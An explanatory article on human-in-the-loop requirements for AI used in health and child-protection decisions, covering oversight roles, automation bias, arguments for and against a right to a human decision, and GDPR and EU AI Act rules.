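# Human-in-the-loop requirements for high-stakes decisions about health and children

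## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve each decision in a partly automated process before it takes effect. Laws, professional bodies and technology companies often require one when artificial intelligence (AI) is used in decisions about someone's health or a child's safety. The phrase covers very different arrangements, from a specialist who studies a scan with software open beside it to a clerk who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day.

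A family doctor may use a digital stethoscope whose software labels a patient's heart sound normal, and the doctor then has to decide whether to send the patient home. At a child-protection hotline, a call worker may receive a report about a child together with a risk score, which ranks the case by the predicted chance of some later event. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool of this kind that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. It uses county records in two statistical models, one estimating the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the other the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest result for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20, and then decides whether to send the case for investigation.

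### In, on and over the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor informs a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensor registers the effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that a decision about a person has no such feedback, and that the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to reassure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the current usage to three fields: aviation, where the human must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise the consequential act; and machine learning, where human corrections become training data.

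Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the AI acts by default and the person can intervene, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a doctor is a gate if the stethoscope software cannot file its "normal" label until the doctor confirms it, and a switch if the software files the label at once and the doctor has an hour to object. Baum and Laux argue that these two roles differ in kind, although engineers have long placed approval and a timed veto next to each other on a single scale of automation.

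Gates and switches produce different results when the person responsible is busy or absent. A patient waits if the system has a gate, which requires a person's approval, but goes home without human review if it has a switch, which lets the software's decision stand unless someone intervenes. Both outcomes can cause harm, and on a child-protection hotline, a report awaiting approval can leave a child waiting for help.

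Someone over the loop sets the rules in advance and reviews overall results. For example, a hospital committee might decide how faint a heart murmur the software may ignore, then review the missed cases every few months. The committee can change how the software treats future patients, but it can't help the patient being seen now. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a sound arrangement needs several layers of oversight at once. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a system designer watches for drift (a loss of accuracy that builds up over many cases), and a compliance officer can order retraining.

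A decision aid, such as the Allegheny tool, gives a score, finding or recommendation to a person who decides. Autonomous AI produces an output that takes effect without a person approving the individual case, even if somebody is on or over the loop. One product can be both. If the stethoscope software sends abnormal recordings to a doctor and clears the rest by itself, it is a decision aid for the patients it flags and autonomous for everyone else. Engineers call this kind of rule deferral. It matters here because the dangerous mistake, labelling a diseased heart "normal", occurs in the group that no doctor sees. A claim that a human is in the loop is therefore informative only if we know which decision it refers to.

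Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop can give better protection than a person in the loop who approves everything, so they reject ranking the positions by safety with "in" at the top. A person who must act for the process to run at all is part of it, and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Baum and Laux concede, however, that the on-the-loop role is harder, because it requires sustained attention without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

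### The jobs a person may have

Legislators who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop*. The paper lists nine possible roles. In decisions about health and children, most of the human's work falls into six jobs.

| Job | The heart sound | The hotline report |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | The doctor chooses whether to refer the patient for a heart scan | The call worker chooses whether to send an investigator |
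| Catching a single error | The doctor hears a murmur despite the "normal" label | The worker sees that a low score does not fit the injuries the caller describes |
| Noticing a malfunction | A clinic finds that one stethoscope labels every recording normal | A supervisor finds that scores dropped across the county after a software update |
| Adding facts the AI lacks | The patient mentions having fainted twice this month | The caller says that a violent relative moved in yesterday |
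| Hearing the person affected | The patient explains why an operation is out of the question | A parent disputes what the caller said |
| Answering for the result | The doctor accounts for a missed diagnosis | A named official explains why the agency closed the report |

Most people expect a human in the loop to catch errors, and a case from outside medicine suggests that this helps but has limits. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, in many cases with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement to be wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with. Even so, a check that leaves almost half the accusations false is a poor safeguard for the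 people accused.

Adding facts is a separate skill, because the AI's output may be correct given the information it had. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that a blood transfusion is available. The estimate would be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal this, so someone has to know that the patient refuses them.

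A government may want a human to hear the person and answer for the result even if the system performs somewhat worse. Crootof and colleagues also list less noble purposes, such as slowing a system down, protecting jobs, or showing that the authorities have done something about automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop today are there mainly for show.

The same person can do one of these jobs well and another badly. In Allegheny County, a technical fault fed wrong inputs to the risk tool, including zeros where the records held real entries, so workers sometimes saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Yet nobody discovered the fault until some time after the tool went live. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a worker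 who sees one strange score cannot tell whether it comes from a broken database query or an ordinary bad prediction. Call workers handle one case at a time, so they are poorly placed to notice the pattern across many cases that would reveal a malfunction.

### Who the human can be

In medicine the human is usually a clinician, and in child protection a call worker, a caseworker or a supervisor. An insurer's reviewer decides whether a health plan will pay for a treatment, often from documents alone. A judge may receive a risk score as one item of evidence among several. Judges in the Basque Country have used a tool that predicts severe violence between partners. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret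 the tool.

Patients and parents belong on the list too. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a feverish baby needs a doctor is in the loop in the strict causal sense, because nothing happens until the parent acts. Parents know things no system has on file, such as how the baby looked an hour ago. But most lack the medical training to tell good advice from bad, and no one else is there to check.

### How attention and trust go wrong

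Engineers met these difficulties decades before hospitals did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined chemical plants and cockpits where a computer ran the process and a human stood by for emergencies. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner by the time they need to step in. Vigilance experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

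Bainbridge's most serious irony concerns judgment. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it does the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument applies fairly well to the hotline. County records hold hundreds of data elements on the people in a report. The county wanted a score because a worker can't use that many systematically, and for the same reason a worker can hardly recompute the score. But the worker can compare the score with information the tool never received, above all the content of the call. Bainbridge's operator was less able to make this kind of check.

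Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is neglecting it, and abuse is when designers and managers automate without regard to the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of the first two. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

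Researchers now usually use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. A doctor shows this bias when she doesn't listen to the heart because the screen reads "normal". De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as that doctor does. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a worker sends investigators because the score is 19, although the caller has just made clear that the report concerns another family.

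Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means disregarding correct AI advice that would have improved the decision. For example, a worker who has seen several high scores turn out to be false alarms might dismiss one that is right. An override is any decision by the person that departs from the AI's recommendation. Overrides can correct mistakes or introduce them, so counting them doesn't show how well people are checking the AI's advice.

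Two kinds of AI mistake underlie both faults. A false positive is an alarm when there is no danger, such as a murmur alert for a healthy heart. A false negative is a missed danger, such as a leaking valve labeled "normal". At the hotline, a false positive can bring investigators into a safe home, and a false negative can mean that nobody is sent to a child in danger. Crootof and colleagues note that tuning a system to catch more true cases will typically produce more false alarms.

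How often each mistake occurs also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases examined in which the predicted event occurs. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a diseased valve, the base rate is 2%. Suppose the stethoscope software detects 90% of diseased hearts and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Among these 1,000 patients, it will raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. In a heart clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same software will raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so more than two in three are real. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers who set alarms without accounting for the base rate.

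The "normal" labels raise the opposite problem. At the 2% base rate, the software issues 884 of them, and only two are wrong. A doctor who rechecks them all will find one mistake in every 442, a rate close to that at which Bainbridge expected attention to fail.

Many requirements for a human rest on the hope that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone, which is called complementarity. This would happen if the doctor and the software each caught murmurs that the other missed. But pairing them does not guarantee this. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

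### Conditions for real control

Whether a person can do any of these jobs depends on how the workplace equips them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four requirements from the idea that the person is there to reduce risk. The person needs the power to change something, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. In discussing when it is fair to hold the human responsible, Crootof and colleagues list "power, information, judgment, and time". Together, these lists imply roughly five working conditions.

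The first condition is information, and the doctor needs the recording itself, not just a single word on a screen. The second is lasting competence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026) recommends periodically testing staff without the system's help, which would expose a doctor who no longer recognises a murmur unaided. The third is time, which is the condition employers can most easily take away without changing any rule. The checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift.

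Authority means that the person can change the result, and it can come in degrees. An Allegheny call worker may set aside most scores alone, but needs a supervisor's agreement to close a report when the score for predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more. The worker can still disagree with the tool in those cases, but doing so takes more effort than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which are controls that appear to work but do nothing, such as a disconnected stop button.

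The last condition is that people face no penalty for using this authority. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Under its checklist, staff should be able to halt an entire system without reprisal if they suspect a fault.

These conditions failed together in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that determined how much help they received, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the way the system presented its output made errors hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

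This is nominal review, in which a person signs but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Such a person may still be in the loop by the causal test, since the process stops without the signature. Under data protection law, a signature is not enough. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes guidance that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Records of how often reviewers agree with the software will seldom show whether an organisation has done this. Over the 442 "normal" labels that contain one mistake, a doctor who listens carefully to every heart and judges each correctly will override the software only once, while a doctor who listens to none will never override it.

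## Why should a person decide about someone's health or a child?

Few people defend nominal review, but it is less clear what a careful reviewer adds when the software is accurate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people already take part in every machine decision, because they choose what to predict, select the data and set the thresholds. Requiring a human is therefore meaningful only if the requirement applies after the software has classified a particular person. For example, a doctor who considers one patient's result would meet the requirement, but a hospital committee that decides how faint a murmur the stethoscope may ignore would not.

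People give at least five reasons for wanting a person present at the moment of a decision about someone's health or a child. Some of these reasons require that the person make the decision, but for others it would be enough if a person explained the result, heard an appeal or set the rules.

### What the patient wants

Suppose a 79-year-old woman has a leaking heart valve. An operation would probably give her several more years, but it carries a small risk of a stroke that would take away her speech. Software may estimate both chances better than her surgeon can, but better estimates wouldn't settle how bad losing her speech would be for her, or how much she wants the extra years.

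Here the argument does support having a person decide, but that person is the patient. The clinician's job is to put her in a position to choose. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, call explaining a diagnosis a moral act because the doctor has to judge how much the patient can take in, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable. They expected AI to outperform doctors at some diagnoses long before it could explain them this way. That is a forecast about technology, and it would no longer hold if software learned to explain well.

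Some patients are still undecided when they arrive, so there is no preference to look up. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians leave room for values, ambivalence and questions in decisions about fertility, prenatal diagnosis and ending a pregnancy.

The case for having a person decide is weaker in diagnosis, because whether a heart valve leaks doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Setting the alarm threshold does involve values, since a lower one catches more disease but frightens more healthy people. However, people can make that choice in advance for all patients. British law seems to draw a similar distinction. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients may refuse AI-guided treatment for any reason, but it is less clear that they may stop a laboratory from running AI on slides of their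 tissue.

### A hearing before someone who can be persuaded

Unlike the heart patient, a parent whose child an agency wants to remove cannot make the decision, because it belongs to a court or an official. The parent can claim a fair process, with notice of the allegations and a chance to answer them before someone who might change their mind and has the power to change the outcome.

Huq collects several arguments for having a person decide. One is that people need to explain and justify themselves, and shutting them out of the decision denies their worth. Some legal scholars think the state earns its moral claim to obedience partly by letting citizens take part. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues found that people who think an official treated them fairly are more willing to comply afterwards, although later researchers have challenged this evidence. If the finding holds, it matters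 a good deal in child protection, where an agency often needs the parent's cooperation for months.

A later appeal might serve the same purpose as having a person decide first. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Software could still decide first under such a right. When an insurer refuses to pay for a scan that can wait, a quick appeal may be enough. But if a child is removed from home and an appeal succeeds three months later, the child can't get back the months spent with strangers. The argument for a human hearing before the decision is therefore much stronger for removing a child than for the hotline's choice to open an investigation, after which somebody will meet the parent anyway.

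### Facts outside the record

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Somebody has to notice a wrong or missing fact before anyone can correct it. A form can have a field for whether another adult lives in the home, but it is less likely to record that the child went quiet when that adult was mentioned. The Allegheny call workers, who were less likely to follow the risk tool when its score was wrong, may have been using information of this kind.

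A caseworker could supply facts without making the decision, by entering new information and letting the software recompute the score. That works for facts the designers anticipated and included a field for. For other facts, the caseworker needs some power to depart from the score.

### The claim not to be only a statistic

Some people object to even an accurate score because it places them in a group and decision-makers then treat them accordingly. This objection usually draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court drew on a related idea of dignity in 2006, when it overturned a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft.

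Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer human deciders. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank a person in minutes, take a dislike to them and discuss their failings in public. Users of Woebot, a chatbot therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A father asking for help with his drinking might prefer a machine for the same reason.

A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Huq, drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith, imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds, but the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing, while the owner would have believed it was blue even if it had been red. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when a decision assigns responsibility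 for something in the past, especially if it is meant to deter, but sees no obvious objection to relying on statistics for predictions.

Suppose a family receives a score of 19 after a hotline call alleging that a father hit his son. Any family with the same records would receive that score, whether or not the father hit his son. The score may be a reasonable basis for deciding whom to visit first, but not for finding that he did it. That finding needs evidence about this family, though this requirement doesn't settle who should weigh the evidence.

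### Harm that nobody can undo

A surgeon can't reverse an amputation, and a court will rarely reverse an adoption. An appeal comes too late in these cases, so any check has to happen before the decision is carried out. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* proposes that the level of protection should depend on several factors, including reversibility, urgency and the patient's capacity to decide.

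The fact that a decision can't be undone most clearly supports an independent check, and a pause where pausing is safe. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as when a stroke patient goes untreated until a specialist is free. Irreversibility alone isn't a reason for a person to decide, because if software makes fewer mistakes than the available people, a permanent outcome is a reason to use the software.

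Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises a different problem with permanent choices. "Opting" is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for a decision that transforms a person and that they can't easily take back. A model can estimate the chance of surviving an amputation, but the patient can only learn what life afterwards is worth to them by living it. Ji worries that a confident recommendation makes that question look settled. Ji therefore wants systems to disclose what they can't know, which values they assume and which alternatives they make harder to see. Institutions should also record the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people return to options that earlier advice closed off.

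### Why children are a special case

An adult can weigh the risk of a stroke for herself, a nine-year-old can do so only in part, and a newborn can't at all. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) issued with UNICEF and other bodies, describes children as distinct rights holders who gradually gain the maturity to use their rights independently of adults. The IPU, an international organisation of parliaments, signed it on 19 January 2026 (IPU, 2026).

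The statement is based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Article 12 gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting them, and requires adults to give that view due weight according to the child's age and maturity. This includes the right to be heard in court and administrative proceedings, either directly or through a representative.

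A prediction alone can't determine what is in a child's best interests. For example, the parents of a four-year-old with cancer might want to stop a painful treatment that has a 10% chance of curing him. Whether that chance is worth the pain is a value judgment that someone must make. An adult patient could make it himself, but the boy is too young, so the decision falls to his parents, or to a court if they and the doctors can't agree.

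A child's right to be heard means that someone has to listen, but that person need not be the one who decides. A guardian or social worker can report a girl's views to the judge, provided the judge takes them seriously. A score computed from past records can't include what she says today. The joint statement also applies this right to the making of AI, by asking for children's participation in policy and design. Their participation is valuable, but teenagers who advised on a tool can't speak for a six-year-old whose case is open this week.

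Parents normally speak for their children, but in a child-protection case the parent may be the suspected danger. A hearing before removal is fairer to the parent, but the child may need to leave immediately. In medicine, an adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, but courts in many countries will order one for a child whose parents refuse it. Under the joint statement, states should follow due process when deciding what is best for a child whose rights seem to compete.

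The conflict also makes appeals lopsided. A parent can appeal against a wrongful removal, but a toddler whom the agency has wrongly left in a dangerous home can't appeal. If people review only the cases that draw a complaint, they will see many of the false positives and few of the false negatives.

### The case against requiring a person

Huq's central argument against a right to a human decision is about accuracy. American courts do not guarantee anyone a correct result, but they require a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases. Under that standard, human and automated systems should be compared by their overall error rates, and Huq cites evidence that software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can perform. Taylor's case proves that a system made an error, but it does not prove that human officials would have made fewer errors.

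Adding a reviewer will not necessarily help either. Suppose software misclassifies 20 of every 1,000 patients. A reviewer corrects half of those errors but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct results. The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30.

Huq thinks something similar happened in American sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not follow them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other research, predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk tool.

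Huq argues that offering human review only to people who receive an unfavorable decision does not solve the problem. People with money, education and confidence will tend to be the ones who appeal, and not all of them will be in the right. Huq imagines an undeserving Elizabeth Taylor appealing alongside the wronged Catherine, before an official who has no easy way to tell which of them deserves to win. Reversing a sound decision can also harm other people. A defendant released on bail may commit a violent crime, or a child may be returned to an abuser.

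Huq has further objections to reviewing cases one by one. If the law fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does, new facts from the individual make no difference. If the system ignores something that does matter, the agency should correct the system for everyone. Officials often give no reasons to people who want them, while the designers of a tool put their reasons into it before anyone uses it.

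Huq therefore suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would at a minimum rule out flawed training data and performance below industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates this as a right to better decisions from humans or machines, and suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to decide. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that this right has failed on every ground, including dignity, and wants the law to foster people's agency through more than a human in the loop.

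Insisting that a person decide can do direct harm. In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgment, which found them far less often. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that the human right to health is a right to the highest attainable standard, which rises with technology, as it did with vaccines. If AI substantially improves care, governments may have a duty not to restrict it needlessly, within the limits of cost, fairness and other rights. On this view, a hospital that insists on a less accurate human reading is withholding better care. Ploug and Holm propose that patients have a right to choose a decision made by AI alone wherever it is likely to turn out better than one with human participation.

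### Replies to the critics

Huq's argument doesn't apply to much of what this section discusses, because Huq excludes decisions with an ethical element, questions of cause and effect, and predictions for which good data don't exist. Whether the 79-year-old should have the operation is partly an ethical question, and so is whether a girl should grow up away from her mother. Labelling a heart sound or ranking hotline reports is closer to what Huq has in mind.

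Even a narrow predictive task involves value judgments. Allegheny County chose to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home, which depends on officials' behaviour as well as on the danger to the child. Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If the 10 errors that the imaginary reviewer corrected were missed heart disease, and the 20 new ones were false alarms that each led to an extra scan, most patients would want the reviewer. People have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, though they could do this when they set the rules rather than in each case.

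Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They criticize the assumption that human judgment is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it, because this comparison leaves those considerations out.

Repairing the system for everyone is worthwhile, but it comes too late for a family whose child has already been removed. Kaminski and Urban therefore want people to be able to challenge individual decisions, in addition to oversight of the whole system. An agency could accept Huq's argument about accuracy and still measure whether such challenges do more good than harm. Huq's evidence about overrides comes mostly from sentencing and probation, so it may not apply to a doctor who can examine the patient again.

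### Rights for the person judged

Another approach gives patients rights they can use themselves. Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed four such rights in a 2025 paper, which the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* summarises. Patients could (1) ask for an explanation, (2) give or withdraw consent, (3) get a second opinion, and (4) refuse to be diagnosed or screened from publicly available data if they had not agreed to it. The fourth is narrower than a right Holm (2024) had listed, to refuse AI altogether and receive "human only" care.

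Ploug and Holm consider consent and refusal weak protection against a faulty diagnosis. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but doesn't correct them, and also loses its benefits. As those benefits grow, people may start to consent out of habit. A second opinion lets the patient keep the first diagnosis and check it.

Ploug and Holm argue that a second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a doctor, as long as that system is independent, because a fixed model given the same recording twice will make the same mistake twice. Doctors who have come to rely on the software may not be independent either. Ploug and Holm don't specify how different the two systems must be, which is a serious gap, since two products trained on similar recordings could miss the same heart murmurs.

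One political argument for a broader right to refuse AI diagnostics and treatment planning is that patients should be able to act on rational concerns about AI's place in society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this justification, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

*Preventive governance* points out that a right to refuse is worth little without an alternative. The gynaecology review proposes respecting a refusal where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. That will be hard to do wherever human-only care has become worse than care that uses software. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights, which lists a right to meaningful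 human contact separately from a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. A hospital could honour the first right but not the second by having a nurse sit down with the patient and go through a result that software produced.

Rights of this kind also assume someone well enough to use them, but patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgment, according to a Bar-Ilan University essay on *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article co-written by Tamar Tavory. In child protection, a parent can't refuse an investigation the way a patient can decline a scan. Explanations and second opinions could still help the parent, but a young child would need another adult to ask for them.

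Ji thinks research on human oversight should focus mainly on whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. Most of it instead examines whether the judge, doctor or caseworker uses the AI well. Even if a county gave its call workers good training, enough time and full authority to override the AI's score, a mother might never learn that the score existed.

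## What do laws and company rules require?

Whether anyone has to tell that mother about the score, or look at her case before acting on it, depends on where she lives, who uses the tool and what data it draws on. The rules that people call "human in the loop" requirements ask for at least four different things:

1. A person makes or approves the decision.
2. A person reviews the decision if someone affected by it asks.
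3. A person can override the system or switch it off.
4. A professional keeps the ability to judge the case independently.

Only the first requires someone to look at every case. A doctor who can override a treatment suggestion but never opens the file satisfies the third, and perhaps the fourth.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closest to the first demand. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Removing a child from home or refusing someone an operation would qualify. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

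The GDPR has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A recital adds that automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child, although recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding by themselves.

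Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems not to apply if a person reads a score and then decides, however little thought the person gives it. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

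Suppose a child-protection agency in the EU buys risk scores from a company, and its workers open an investigation into nearly every family that scores 18 or more. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would count as the decision, even though a worker signs off on each investigation. The comparison is imperfect because the case was about contracts, and the court didn't say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing on it "strongly".

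In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations where automated decisions are allowed. Under this wording, a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The July 2026 changes to the EU's AI rules did not change Article 22.

Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of them as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. For most decisions, a person therefore no longer has to be involved beforehand, but human review must be available afterwards. Parliament kept the older restrictions for sensitive data, including health records, so the change affects clinics less than lenders.

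The British act defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The data protection regulator's long-standing guidance is that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it with other factors instead of applying it routinely. Nominal review would fail this test, and so would a hotline worker who is allowed to depart from a score but passes every one along unread.

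### What the AI Act asks of the person in charge

The EU's AI Act makes the third demand, a person who can override. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule for systems that the act classifies as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the provider must enable the people in charge to do five things:

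1. **Understand and monitor the system.** A doctor with a digital stethoscope would need to know, for example, that the software is unreliable on newborns. Somebody would also need a way to notice a device that labels every heart normal.
2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the only one of the five that concerns the overseer's own mind. A warning on the screen might be enough, although a doctor can know about the bias and still give in to it.
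3. **Interpret the output correctly.** "Normal" could mean that the heart is healthy, or only that the software heard no murmur.
4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system at all.
5. **Intervene or stop the system** so that it halts in a safe state. For a pump that adjusts a diabetic child's insulin, simply cutting the power may not be safe.

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Nothing in the list requires a person to approve each output, so Article 14 doesn't require a hospital to have anyone confirm an AI diagnosis before acting on it. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

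The article is also mostly about design. It requires the provider to make oversight possible, while Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is the only working condition needed for oversight that is missing from that list, although a court might read "support" to include it. Article 26 would also require organisations to tell people when using a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

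The duty to train staff is now weaker. The act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, requires them only to take measures that support this understanding, and says they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

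Even after those dates, many systems won't have to comply for a while. If a company sells the first unit of a stethoscope model in July 2028, it may go on selling that model without meeting the new rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however old, must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. It could limit Article 14 in this way, so medical devices may end up with a somewhat different oversight rule from the one above.

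### Are child-protection scores covered?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include risk scores for child-protection hotlines. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full, has eight areas, and none of its entries mentions child protection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the entries as exhaustive, so a tool is not high-risk merely because it resembles the ones listed.

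Whether a score falls under one of these entries depends on who uses it and for what. One entry covers tools that police use to estimate someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. The European Commission gives the example of a system that estimates the danger to a victim of domestic violence, partly from social services records. The entry would also cover similar software if police used it to estimate the danger to a child. But it applies only to law enforcement and those acting for it, so a social worker could use the same software on the same family without being covered by this entry.

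Another entry covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes software that ranks people for limited hours of home care, and the draft guidelines count social services and childcare as essential. A score used to decide which struggling families get a nursery place would probably be high-risk. An investigation fits this entry less easily, because the draft guidelines describe things that people apply for or receive to improve their standard of living, and few parents would see an investigation that way. None of the examples under this entry involves child protection.

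Two further entries come close to covering a tool like Allegheny County's. One concerns emergency calls and the dispatch of services such as police and ambulances. It might cover a hotline that handled emergencies, but not one that sends a caseworker within a few days. The other covers tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, so it might include a score put before a family court. Under the current wording, a tool like Allegheny County's would most likely fall outside the list, but the GDPR would still apply to it in the EU.

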